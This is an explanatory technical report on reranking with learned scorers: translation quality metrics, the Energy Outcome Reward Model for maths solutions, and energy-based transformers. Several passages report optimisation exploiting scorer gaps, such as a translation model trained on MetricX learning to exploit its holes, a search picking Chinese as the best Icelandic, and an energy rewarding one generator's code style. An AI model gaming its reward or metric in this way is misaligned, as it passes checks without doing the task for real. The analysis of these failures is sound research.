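Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, used a procedure very close to energy reranking. A network called KIWI22 estimates a translation's quality from the source and the translation alone, so with its sign reversed its score would work as a joint energy. They drew up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes and kept the one with the best score. Four bilingual annotators then rated English-to-Japanese translations on 50 text segments for each model size:

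| Model size (parameters) | One random sample | Best of 1,024 by KIWI22 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

The reference translations scored 73.5. People confirmed the gains, so BLEU was the misleading metric in this experiment. Averaged over six language pairs with plentiful data, it rose only until about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly.

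An earlier study with a stronger baseline found less benefit. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, selected among 128 translations from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, and compared the results with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. For six language pairs, raters marked every error in the translations of 400 source segments. Selection by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. In four cases it was significantly worse, although other neural metrics rated those selections significantly better.

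The baselines explain part of the disagreement. Tan and colleagues compared against one random sample, which can easily contain an error that greedy decoding would avoid, and their largest gains came with the weaker models. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that selection used to help mainly by improving fluency, so there is less to gain now that language models write fluently. In their data, selection by a single metric usually improved fluency for languages with plentiful training data, but it reduced accuracy for most language pairs.

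One of their examples is a Chinese customer review. The customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics selected a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The English sounds natural, but the rater marked a serious accuracy error. Two other metrics gave this translation low scores, which may be why combining metrics worked better. Choosing the translation with the best average rank across several metrics significantly beat greedy decoding.

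The same data suggest how much an energy could gain by imitating BLEU perfectly. Kovacs and colleagues compared sentence-level BLEU, calculated with the real reference, with the human ratings and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.05 and 0.11. Leaving ties aside, a correlation of 0.1 means agreement on roughly 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A perfect copy of BLEU would therefore have been barely better than chance at finding the better translation. These candidates were harder to tell apart than usual, because they came from a strong model and some metric had already selected most of them. But *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), which compared translations from several systems, also found that BLEU's agreement with human rankings was close to random from Spanish to Esperanto, though moderate in the other direction. COMET and a similar learned metric,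 MetricX, did better in both directions.

The original gains are hard to interpret because Bhattacharyya and colleagues trained on BLEU and measured success in BLEU, without human ratings. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, call this practice metric interference. In their English-to-Chinese test, selecting among 20 candidates with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38, while BLEU fell from 44.46 to 40.21. They also found that selection had inflated COMET relative to human scores. Evaluating with a second metric only partly solves the problem, because selecting by one neural metric also inflated the scores of others that correlate with it.

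The organisers of WMT25, an annual translation competition, also warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that rerank their outputs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Professional annotators judged the systems for the official results, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025).

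### A Chinese sentence for an Icelandic one

The gains Tan and colleagues found for Japanese did not carry over to Icelandic, in which the Qwen models were far less capable. As the number of candidates grew, neural metric scores rose steadily, but chrF++, which counts matching words and letter sequences, fell for every model except the largest.

One English sentence about the oversight of jails shows why. The single sample was garbled Icelandic with a KIWI22 score of 0.30. The best of 256 had a passage of Chinese in the middle and scored 0.41. The best of 1,024 was almost entirely Chinese and scored 0.80. The Chinese conveys much of the English sentence's meaning, which may explain the score, but it is useless to someone who needs Icelandic. With a few candidates, the system had only bad Icelandic to choose from. The larger sets also contained a kind of error that KIWI22 doesn't penalise.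 The neural metrics used for evaluation didn't penalise it either, even though they use the Icelandic reference.

Newer metrics have such gaps too. *Mending the Holes* (2026) collects bad translations that get good MetricX scores, and reports that a translation model trained to maximise the metric learns to exploit these gaps.

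## An energy trained on right and wrong solutions

Translation metrics measure resemblance to a reference or predict people's ratings, so they can miss a wrong year. Most mathematics exercises have a single right answer, so a program can label a solution as correct or incorrect by checking its final number. Jiang and colleagues used such labels to train the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM). It assigns an energy to each chain of thought, a solution with its steps written out, so that the one with the lowest energy can be selected.

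EORM is a transformer encoder, a bidirectional network like BERT. Its input is the question and one solution, joined into a single text with an extra marker at the front. A small output network converts the encoder's representation of that marker into one number. Jiang and colleagues call the model lightweight, but its size is unclear. Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, report 55 million parameters, but Jiang and colleagues' settings imply about ten times as many. With a width of 4,096 and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 word pieces, the table of word-piece vectors alone has 206 million parameters, and each of the two layers adds about 200 million. The two figures may describe different versions. Either size would be small compared with the language models that write the solutions, which have 7 or 8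 billion parameters.

The training problems come from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems. Five language models each wrote 256 solutions per problem. The researchers kept every attempt, which gave them about 15 million solutions, all labelled without human review.

The loss is the pairwise one introduced earlier, averaged over every pairing of a correct solution (from the set Y₊) with an incorrect one (from Y₋) to the same problem:

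$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|Y_+||Y_-|}\sum_{y_+ \in Y_+}\sum_{y_- \in Y_-}\log\bigl(1+\exp(E(y_+)-E(y_-))\bigr).$$

A pair with equal energies contributes log 2, or 0.69, to the loss. If the correct solution's energy is lower by 2, the pair contributes 0.13, and if it is higher by 2, the pair contributes 2.13. The loss is about seven times as steep in the second case, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. Problems that the language models always or never solve give no pairs, so the network learns nothing from them. When Manchingal and colleagues trained an energy with the same loss on GSM8K, only 2,464 of the 7,473 training problems had both correct and incorrect solutions.

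### The energy as a negative logit

A classifier that predicts whether a solution is correct usually outputs a logit, the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability that the solution is correct, its logit is

$$s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Jiang and colleagues interpret energies as negative logits, although EORM never computes p. To see why this is reasonable, take two solutions to the same question, with probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being correct, and suppose that exactly one of them is. If their chances are independent before we learn this, the probability that the first is the correct one is

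$$\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(s_2-s_1)}.$$

Replacing each logit s with −E turns the right-hand side into 1/(1 + exp(E₁ − E₂)). Its negative logarithm is log(1 + exp(E₁ − E₂)), which is exactly the loss for a pair whose first solution is correct. Training therefore teaches the network to guess which of two solutions is the right one, and the best possible energy is

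$$E^*(x,y) = -\log\frac{p}{1-p} + c(x),$$

where c(x) is the free offset.

Suppose an easy question has two solutions, one with a 90% chance of being correct and the other with a 60% chance. Their odds are 9 and 1.5, a ratio of six. On a hard question, the chances are 20% and 4%, so the odds are 0.25 and about 0.042, which is also a ratio of six. The ideal energy gap is therefore log 6, or 1.79, for both questions. Lowest-energy selection picks the better solution each time, but that solution is correct 90% of the time on the easy question and 20% on the hard one. A classifier trained on the same labels one solution at a time would have to give the two selected solutions different logits, 2.2 and −1.4.

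### Whether the energy form adds anything

If the reward is defined as the negative of the energy, EORM's loss is the standard loss for reward models trained on human preferences. The only difference is that an automatic check of the final answer, rather than a person, determines which solution in each pair is better. EORM doesn't generate text from its energy or estimate a partition function, so calling the score an energy doesn't change the training or the ranking.

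Training on pairs could still help. A classifier trained on one solution at a time can reduce its loss by learning which questions are easy, but this doesn't help it choose between two solutions to the same question. Learning this doesn't reduce a pairwise loss. Measuring the benefit would require training a conventional outcome verifier of the same size on the same 15 million labels, and Jiang and colleagues report no such test. They compare EORM with outcome reward models in a table of features and in one worked example. In the table, EORM differs only in being lightweight and in using "internal indicators" as its reward. But a conventional verifier can also be small, and it has logits too.

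### Accuracy on GSM8K and MATH

For the main tests, each language model wrote 256 solutions to every test problem, and EORM chose one. The figures are percentages of problems with the right final answer:

| Base model | GSM8K, model alone | GSM8K with EORM | MATH, model alone | MATH with EORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 48.8 |
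| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.5 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

The gains are very large for the weaker models and small for Qwen2.5. Jiang and colleagues also report that accuracy generally rises with the number of solutions, and that a moderate number often gives much of the benefit.

The results do not include majority voting, which keeps the most common final answer and needs no training. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a vote among 256 solutions will almost always be right. Some of the improvement in the table could therefore come from having 256 attempts, regardless of how one is chosen.

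Most of the competing entries are language models fine-tuned for mathematics. This makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a user could do both: fine-tune a model and then rerank its solutions. EORM scores higher than most of these models, but not all. On MATH, WizardMath's version of Mistral scored 55.4%, compared with 48.8% for plain Mistral with EORM. On GSM8K, a version of DeepSeekMath trained by reinforcement learning scored 88.2%, compared with 84.2% with EORM.

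The five base models date from 2023 and 2024, and the benchmarks no longer distinguish leading systems from one another. Manchingal and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic models from early 2026, one attempt at each GSM8K problem, and both scored 97.0%. They also consider GSM8K partly contaminated, meaning language models have probably seen some of its problems in training.

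### New problems and new generators

EORM did well on exams that were not in its training data. Jiang and colleagues tested it on two American competitions (AIME 2024 and AMC) and on mathematics questions from the SAT and the Gaokao, China's university entrance exam, with 64 solutions per problem. Llama 3's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 49.9%, and Qwen2.5's from 61.1% to 74.3%. Some of these tests are very small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so Llama 3's rise from 3.3% to 10.0% there means it solved three problems instead of one.

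The paper's closest comparison with voting is against TTRL, which trains a language model further on the test questions, using the model's own majority answers as labels. TTRL averaged 46.5% with Llama 3 and 73.5% with Qwen2.5. EORM averaged 3.4 points higher with Llama 3 and 0.8 points higher with Qwen2.5, but it had millions of correctness labels, while TTRL had none.

Both language models had contributed solutions to EORM's training set. When the researchers retrained EORM without the solutions of the model under test, the averages on the four exams fell to 40.5% and 64.4%, about a quarter of the original gain. Something similar happened on MATH, where this version kept between 17% and 28% of the gain for four of the five models and 65% for Llama 3. On GSM8K it kept 87% of the gain for DeepSeekMath and none for Llama 3, which scored 76.6% with or without it. (The paper's text describes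 a rise from 42.9% to 76.6% for Llama 3, but 42.9% is Mistral's score.)

So EORM generalized better to new problems than to a new generator. Bakhtin and colleagues found the reverse for energies that detect machine text. Much of what EORM learned seems to concern the errors that particular language models make. Anyone using such an energy with a new model should probably first collect labelled solutions from that model.

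### A successor from 2026

Manchingal and colleagues trained an energy with EORM's loss and did include majority voting. They attached five small sets of trainable parameters to one pretrained encoder of 149 million parameters and averaged the five resulting energies. Four language models with 7 to 26 billion parameters supplied 32 candidates per problem. Besides GSM8K, the tasks included MuSR, which asks questions about long stories, and TACO, a set of programming problems:

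| Task | Random candidate | Majority vote | Lowest energy | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| MuSR | 56.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 86.1% |
| TACO | 46.6% | 36.4% | 88.6% | 100.0% |

Voting and the energy are practically tied on GSM8K, with a difference of four problems out of 1,319. On MuSR, the energy leads by five problems out of 151. Voting doesn't work for programs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The better baseline on TACO is a single answer generated without random sampling. It scored 86.4%, which is two problems out of 88 below the energy.

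The training loss helps explain the small gain on MuSR. A network that gave every solution the same energy would have a loss of 0.69. On problems held back from training, the loss was about 0.06 for GSM8K but about 0.65 for MuSR, barely better than that network's. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same MuSR candidates from 1 to 10, choosing the candidate with the top score gave 73.5%, but this took 32 calls to a much larger model for each problem.

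On a travel-planning task, the researchers combined the learned energy with exact checks of budgets, routes and other requirements. Plans chosen by the learned energy alone had an average violation score of 0.058, compared with 0.231 for random plans. The exact checks alone gave 0.038, and the two together gave 0.046. Adding the learned energy to the exact checks therefore slightly worsened the violation score, though it may have improved qualities of the plans that this score doesn't measure.

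The energies did not transfer reliably. One trained on GSM8K chose correct solutions to 65.6% of problems from MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, while random choice scored 68.4%. Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to the network having learned the solutions' format. They also trained an energy on solutions from a single Qwen model and tested it on candidates from all four generators. It scored 69.5% on MuSR, slightly above the energy trained on all four, but 90.5% on GSM8K, below the 92.7% for random choice. The researchers take this experiment as confirmation that the energy doesn't depend on the training generator's style, but only the MuSR result supports that conclusion.

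On TACO, the network learned a shortcut by recognising code from Gemma, one of the four generators, and giving it low energies. Gemma was right on 85% of its training programs, while the average over all four generators was 32%. The researchers confirmed the shortcut by swapping the formatting styles of programs, then retrained only the output networks on data balanced between the generators. Afterwards, programs from the different generators were selected about equally often. Correctness labels alone didn't prevent the problem, because Gemma's style predicted correctness in the training data.

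None of this tests EORM independently. Manchingal and colleagues list it at 90.7% on GSM8K, the same figure Jiang and colleagues reported for Llama 3, which came from a different set of solutions. They also compare their energy with Skywork-Reward, an 8-billion-parameter reward model that scored only 82.1% on GSM8K and 62.3% on MuSR. But that model learned from different data, so we still don't know whether the energy form makes a difference when the labels are the same.

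### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Although the labels cover only final answers, Jiang and colleagues suggest that EORM can detect errors in the steps. Their example is a GSM8K question with two responses, one chosen by EORM and one by an outcome reward model, each shown with its energy. This can show that the energy ranked two solutions sensibly on one question, but not that the network found the faulty step, because EORM outputs one number for the whole text. Solutions with a faulty step usually also end in a wrong answer, so the outcome labels would teach the network to rank them low anyway. A better test would use solutions that contain a faulty step but still end in the right answer.

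An error in an illustration by Manchingal and colleagues shows how easily a checker can catch one mistake and miss another. Someone buys three books at $12 each and two pens at $4 each, and pays with $50. The faulty solution adds 36 and 8 to get 42, then subtracts 42 from 50 to get 12. The illustration corrects only the subtraction and gives $8 as the "verified answer". But 36 and 8 make 44, so the right change is $6. The error doesn't affect the paper's results.

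A solution might add 36 and 8 to get 42 and then write 50 − 42 = 6. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer is right and the solution gets the label "correct". Training will push its energy below that of a solution that adds correctly and makes a mistake only in the last subtraction.

Jiang and colleagues argue that EORM might still give a higher energy to a solution whose errors happen to lead to the right answer, if it has learned to penalise patterns typical of mistakes. This is plausible for an imperfect network. Suppose 5% of training solutions with an arithmetic slip reach the right answer, compared with 80% of those without one. If a network can detect slips but can't compute the answer itself, the best energies for it to assign are 2.9 to the first group and −1.4 to the second, leaving the offset aside. The lucky solution would then rank low. But a network that could also compute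 the answer would detect that the lucky solution ends correctly and give it a lower energy. Better training on these labels would therefore make the energy a worse guide to the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that outcome labels may fail to distinguish sound reasoning from coincidence.

These cases are not rare. According to OpenTrain AI's *Process Reward Models vs Outcome Reward Models for Reasoning Systems*, Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that feedback on individual steps reduced the share of correct-answer GSM8K solutions with reasoning errors from 14.0% to 3.4%. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports the same problem when outcome labels train the language model itself. One of its methods checks whether the reasoning leads to the answer by having a second model predict the answer from the question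 and the reasoning.

A solution that reaches the right answer by luck is good enough for someone who needs only the number, but a student who copies its method is likely to get the next problem wrong. Labeling each step addresses this directly, but the labels cost more to collect and don't always improve the choice of answers. OpenTrain AI cites a comparison across 14 domains in which ordinary outcome and step-level reward models performed about equally well. On the GSM8K candidates of Manchingal and colleagues, the step-level model Math-Shepherd chose a correct answer for 94.2% of problems, less often than either the energy or a majority vote.

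## How an energy-based transformer makes and scores a prediction

EORM scores solutions that other models write, while the energy-based transformer (EBT) uses the same energy to make a prediction and to score it. Gladstone and colleagues introduced EBT in July 2025 and later published it at the machine learning conference ICLR. It learns from ordinary text, images or video, so it needs no correctness labels.

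An ordinary language model processes a passage once and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An EBT takes the passage and a proposed set of these probabilities as input, and outputs one energy for the pair. In the text version, a candidate is a probability distribution over the next token, not a sentence, an answer, or a single token. In these experiments, each candidate is a list of 50,277 numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers can change gradually, which energy descent requires.

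Gladstone and colleagues built two variants. One works from left to right, like the GPT language models, and predicts text or the next frame of a video. It processes every position in a passage in parallel and computes each candidate's energy from the candidate and the real tokens before it. The other is bidirectional, and they used it to remove noise from images.

### From random numbers to a distribution

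To predict one token, the system goes through these steps:

1. Draw a random number for each token in the vocabulary, and convert the numbers into probabilities.
2. Feed the passage and these probabilities into the network, which returns an energy.
3. Compute the gradient of the energy with respect to the candidate's numbers.
4. Move the numbers a short way against the gradient, leaving the network's own parameters unchanged.
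5. Repeat from step 2 with the new candidate.

Here is one invented step for the passage "The cat sat on the", with a vocabulary of only three words and a step size of 2:

| | mat | moon | of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
| As probabilities | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| Gradient of the energy | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After the step | 2.0 | −0.1 | −1.0 |
| As probabilities | 85% | 10% | 4% |

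The gradient for "mat" is negative, so raising the number for "mat" lowers the energy. The step raises that number by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

A user can use extra computation to take more descent steps, which Gladstone and colleagues call thinking longer, or to run the descent from several random starts and keep the final candidate with the lowest energy, which they call self-verification. Self-verification is lowest-energy selection, but for text it chooses among distributions for a single token, so the system would have to repeat the procedure 200 times to write a 200-token solution.

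### Training on the end of the descent

Training runs the same descent for two or three steps, then compares the final distribution with the actual next token. *Transformers Energized*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, describes the target as a list with 1 for the right token and 0 for all the others. The loss is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability of the actual next token in the final distribution. If that token is "mat" in the example, the loss would be 1.39 for the random start and is 0.16 after the step. For images, the loss is the mean squared difference between the final candidate and the clean image.

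Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ so that the descent ends in a better place. With a single step, the candidate and the loss are

$$\hat y_1 = \hat y_0 - \alpha \nabla_{\hat y} E_\theta(x, \hat y_0), \qquad L = J(\hat y_1, y),$$

where J is the cross-entropy or squared error and y is the real continuation. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to one parameter is

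$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = -\alpha \, \nabla_{\hat y} J(\hat y_1, y) \cdot \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \nabla_{\hat y} E_\theta(x, \hat y_0).$$

The last factor is the derivative of a gradient, so training needs second derivatives of the energy. With several steps, the chain rule also goes back through the earlier steps, because each candidate depends on the one before it. A standard shortcut keeps the computation manageable, but Gladstone and colleagues still estimate that each step of descent takes 3.33 times as much compute as an ordinary transformer's training step. Two steps therefore take 6.66 times as much. Gladstone and colleagues could not train successfully with more than three steps, because the long chains of derivatives made training unstable.

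The researchers used two training recipes. For most of the experiments on how performance grows with model size and data, they took a loss after each of two steps and blocked derivatives from passing between the steps. For the experiments on extra computation at inference, they took the loss only after the last of two or three steps and left the steps connected. (The main text describes differentiating through the entire descent, although an appendix says that this second recipe truncates the backward pass.)

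The second recipe also includes three techniques for shaping the energy landscape. Random noise in each update moves candidates off the direct route, so training shapes more of the surrounding landscape. Random step sizes vary the routes candidates take towards the answer. A replay buffer stores candidates from earlier descents so that training can continue from them. This imitates longer descents and shapes the landscape near its low points.

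### What the loss leaves free

Gladstone and colleagues write that supervising only the end of the descent lets the model learn an energy for every prediction "according to its likelihood". Whether the model must learn such energies depends on the loss. The analysis of that loss, from here to the end of the next subsection, is this report's own and does not come from their paper.

The loss never uses the energy's value. In the three-word example, the new candidate depends only on the gradient, so it would be the same whether the starting energy was 3 or 3,000. The offset c(x) doesn't affect the gradient, so the loss leaves it unconstrained, as a pairwise ranking loss does. In text, the passage x grows with every token, and each position can have a different offset. Two complete answers share a context only until they first differ, so the sums of their energies would include different sets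 of offsets.

In the recipe with a loss after each step, even energies for the same token may not be comparable across steps. The network also receives the step number as input, so the energy function changes from one step to the next.

Gladstone and colleagues compare energies to the scores of reward models, for which only relative values matter. But reward models are usually trained on comparisons between answers, and the EBT's loss includes no comparison between the energies of two candidates. EORM's pairwise loss does, and it trains the model to give correct solutions lower energy than incorrect ones.

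The difference in energy between two points equals the sum of the slopes along any path between them. So if training has shaped the slopes along a whole descent, it has also set how far the energy falls during that descent. But the difference in depth between two separate minima depends on the slopes between them, including those in any regions that no training descent has passed through.

Dai and Du make a related point about Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization (IREM), a forerunner of the EBT. Its loss targets the solution that the descent reaches, not the energy of that solution. They add that this isn't maximum likelihood training for the distribution exp(−E)/Z, and that training with a fixed number of steps doesn't guarantee that more steps will improve the prediction. Yilun Du helped develop both IREM and the EBT, so he knows the method firsthand.

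They give a similar warning about score matching, which trains a model on the slopes of the data's log-probability. The learned slopes are inaccurate in the sparse regions between clusters of data. Gladstone and colleagues note that their procedure can be seen as a form of denoising score matching, which adds noise to the data and helps fill in those regions.

A one-dimensional example shows how two minima can end up in the wrong order. Let the candidate be a single number y, with 1 as the correct answer, and let training use squared error and a step size of 0.5. The random starts are spread evenly between −0.2 and 1.8. Above zero, the energy is (y − 1)², whose slope is 2(y − 1). One step takes any candidate there to

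$$y - 0.5 \times 2(y-1) = 1,$$

which is exactly right. Between −0.2 and 0 the slope is 2(y + 1), so one step takes the candidate to −1, which is wrong. The landscape has a second minimum there, and candidates that reach either minimum stay put.

No training candidate ever lands between −0.9 and −0.3, because the step from the start to −1 jumps over that stretch. The energy can therefore fall by a small or a large amount across it without changing any descent. Here are two smooth ways to fill in the gap:

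| | Landscape A | Landscape B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy of the correct answer, y = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy of the wrong answer, y = −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Average training loss | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Correct after one random start | 90% | 90% |
| Correct after keeping the lowest energy of 10 | nearly 100% | 35% |

A tenth of the starts end at −1, where the squared error is 4, so the average loss is 0.4 in both landscapes. Training can reduce that loss by changing the slopes below zero so that those starts also move towards 1. But as long as the wrong minimum exists, the loss is the same whether its energy is higher or lower than that of the correct one. This difference strongly affects selection. In landscape A, selection fails only if all ten starts end at −1. In landscape B, it fails if even one does, so its chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%.

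Noise and random step sizes would place some candidates in the gap, and training would change the slopes there to move them towards 1. That would tend to raise the energy at −1, so these techniques address a weakness in the method. How well they work depends on how much of the region between minima training covers, and good coverage is hard to ensure with 50,277 dimensions instead of one.

In an appendix, Gladstone and colleagues say that their interpretation of an energy as a relative likelihood assumes that the landscape is well formed and the descent well behaved. They called the energy an "unnormalized probability" in the original version of their abstract, but just an energy value in the conference version.

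### When every start leads to the same place

According to Gladstone and colleagues, training pushes the energy landscape to be convex around the true answer, like a bowl with its lowest point at that answer. If training succeeds, each input has only one minimum, and every restart moves toward the same prediction.

A single energy minimum suits next-token prediction, because one distribution can cover several possible words. Suppose that "mat" follows a certain passage 60% of the time and "floor" follows it 40%. A prediction of exactly 60% and 40% has an average cross-entropy of 0.67, compared with 0.98 for a prediction of 90% and 10%. The ideal prediction matches the frequencies in the training text, so "mat" and "floor" don't need separate minima.

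Images are different because averaging two good pictures usually produces a bad one. In small tests of generating images from captions, Gladstone and colleagues often got blurred results. They attribute the blur to the convex landscape merging the many pictures that fit a caption.

In the bowl E = (y − 1)², which has only one minimum, selecting the lowest energy keeps the candidate closest to that minimum. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 1. After two steps, a candidate that started at 0.5 has reached 0.68, with an energy of 0.10, while one that started at 3 has reached only 2.28, with an energy of 1.64. Selection therefore keeps 0.68.

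Choosing the lowest-energy candidate improves the prediction if the network's energy minimum is at the correct answer. Selection then compensates for an unfinished descent, much as more steps would. But if the correct answer is 3 and the network has put its minimum at 1, selection keeps 0.68 and discards 2.28, which is much closer to 3. This happens because the energy measures the distance to the network's own answer, as in LeCun and Huang's squared-distance example.

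Selecting the lowest-energy result from several restarts can therefore improve performance even when all the restarts are converging on the same prediction, because some get closer to it than others. To show that energy can be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, an experiment would have to compare candidates that have converged on different predictions.

As with residual energies, even a perfectly placed minimum would only match the training text, including its popular errors. If most documents continue "The Great Wall of China is visible from" with "space", the ideal distribution gives "space" the highest probability, even though the claim is a myth.

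### The case for calling the energy a verifier

Gladstone and colleagues give three main arguments for describing the energy as a verifier: checking an answer is easier than generating one, verifiers generalise better than generators, and using a single network for both roles avoids the problems of a separate verifier. They support the first with complexity theory, cryptography and the example of a maze, where checking a given path is easier than finding one. In a blog post, they give this idea as one of two likely reasons why the EBT's performance improved faster with data than an ordinary transformer's.

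For many problems, checking an answer seems much easier than finding one. You can quickly check a completed Sudoku by looking at its 27 rows, columns and boxes, but nobody knows a solving method that stays fast as the puzzle gets larger. Gladstone and colleagues write that checking can be shown to be exponentially easier. This is unproven as a general statement, because no one has shown that any problem with quickly checkable solutions is that hard to solve.

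The maze is a weaker example than it looks because finding a path isn't hard for a computer. A program can explore outwards from the entrance, visiting each square at most once, and will find a way out if there is one. Checking a path takes even less work.

A more serious problem is that complexity theory describes exact checkers, whereas an EBT's energy function is learned. An exact maze checker follows the path and confirms that each move leads to an open neighbouring square and that the path ends at the exit. It has been given the rules, so it never accepts an invalid path. An EBT has to infer any such rules from examples, and its training never tests directly whether it has inferred them. It could learn to recognise paths that look typical, which would be quick to compute but would sometimes give a low energy to a path that runs through a wall. Experiments are needed to show whether a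 learned function keeps the advantage of an exact checker, and the answer may differ from task to task.

For some tasks, checking an answer is no easier than producing it. The blog post uses 57 × 63 as an example of a question that a person would work out and then check. The obvious way to check the answer, 3,591, is to multiply again. Some partial checks are quicker, such as confirming that the last digit is 1, since 7 × 3 = 21. A network that learned this rule would be a useful filter, rejecting about nine in ten random wrong answers, but it would be far from verifying an answer because it would still accept wrong ones such as 3,581.

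Predicting the next token of ordinary text is even less like the maze. A checker can compare a proposed path with the map, but a proposed distribution of 60% "mat" and 40% "floor" contains nothing that would help it decide whether those percentages are right. The checker would have to know how often each word follows the passage, and with that knowledge it could have made the prediction itself. An ordinary language model also already scores every possible next token in one pass by giving each a probability. An EBT adds a score for the distribution as a whole.

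The second argument, about generalisation, also relies on mazes. A model trained to solve small mazes may fail on large ones, while a verifier that has learned whether a path is correct should transfer more easily. This holds for an exact checker, because its rule for a single move is the same in a maze of any size. A learned verifier would transfer this well only if it had learned that rule. If it had instead learned the usual length or shape of correct paths, it would fail on larger mazes just as a generator might. Gladstone and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which energy-based models generalised well on puzzles, which is more relevant evidence than the analogy.

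### One network as generator and verifier

The third argument concerns searches that exploit a separate verifier's errors. Such a search can find bad candidates that score well, like the Chinese sentence that a quality metric ranked as the best Icelandic translation. Gladstone and colleagues attribute these adversarial dynamics to keeping the generator and the verifier apart. In an EBT, the generator is the gradient of the verifier, and they write that this coupling "resolves scalability and adversarial issues".

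The way the model is trained could plausibly make low energy a sign of a correct answer. Training runs the descent and computes the loss on the candidate where it ends. If the network has given a wrong candidate a low energy and the descent reaches it, the loss rises and training adjusts the energies the network assigns. A verifier trained separately on a fixed collection of answers isn't corrected in this way.

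But training corrects only the false minima that its descents reach. These descents take two or three steps from a random start, with a replay buffer to imitate longer ones. At inference, a user may take many more steps, try many more starts, or give the model an unfamiliar kind of passage, and any of these can lead to a false minimum that training never penalised. Dai and Du describe the same limitation in contrastive divergence, an older training method that starts from real data and takes a few steps, so it rarely reaches and corrects minima far from the data.

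Using one model to both make and score predictions also doesn't remove the pressure to exploit the scoring, because descent searches for whatever prediction gets a low energy. Gladstone and colleagues compare their model to a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They liken computing the energy to the discriminator, and descent to the generator trying to fool it.

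The researchers' results support a weaker claim than "resolves". In an appendix, they report that, for models trained on less data, choosing the lowest-energy prediction from ten candidates was sometimes worse than choosing it from two. They think this probably happened because a bad prediction had a low energy, and they found that the problem diminished with more training.

Dai and Du explain that a system with a separate generator can limit how far the search moves from the generator's usual output, which limits how much the search can exploit an inaccurate verifier. In residual energy models, the language model provided this limit by assigning nonsense a tiny probability. An EBT that starts from random numbers has no second model to limit its search.

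A separate verifier can also catch mistakes that the generator misses, provided that the two make different mistakes. In an EBT, the same parameters determine both the answer that the descent reaches and the energy of that answer. If the network has wrongly learned that 57 × 63 is 3,581, the descent will lead to 3,581 and the energy there will be low. Further restarts would probably reach the same answer with the same low energy, whereas a calculator would give 3,591.

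## What the energy-based transformer experiments measured

If an EBT gives mistakes higher energy, keeping the candidate with the lowest energy should improve the model's predictions. Gladstone and colleagues tested this on language models they trained from scratch. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, not whether its answers are right.

### Small models, scored on the next token

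The researchers trained an energy-based transformer (EBT) and an ordinary transformer on the same web text. Training ran for a million steps, each using 128 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 33 billion tokens. The ordinary model followed Transformer++, a standard recipe from Meta's Llama 2.

The paper gives two conflicting sizes for these models. One appendix passage lists them as "xxs", with 6.18 million parameters outside the token embeddings, while a table of settings lists them as "Small", with 48.8 million. They were almost certainly xxs, because the table also gives a learning rate of 0.0012, which the paper uses for xxs models, rather than the 0.0006 it uses for small ones. That makes them about a thousandth as large as the models whose solutions EORM ranked.

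The tests used four sets of text that differ from the training data. GSM8K has word problems with worked solutions, SQuAD has questions about short passages, and BigBench Elementary Math QA has simple math questions. BigBench Dyck Languages has strings of brackets that must be closed in the right order. For example, "( [ { } ]" needs a final ")". Gladstone and colleagues measured perplexity instead of accuracy because models this small get few answers right on many of these tests. They add that perplexity often changes more smoothly than accuracy as computation increases.

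To compute perplexity, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, regardless of what it predicted earlier. On GSM8K, the model therefore predicts each token of the reference solution from the correct working up to that point, and never writes a solution of its own.

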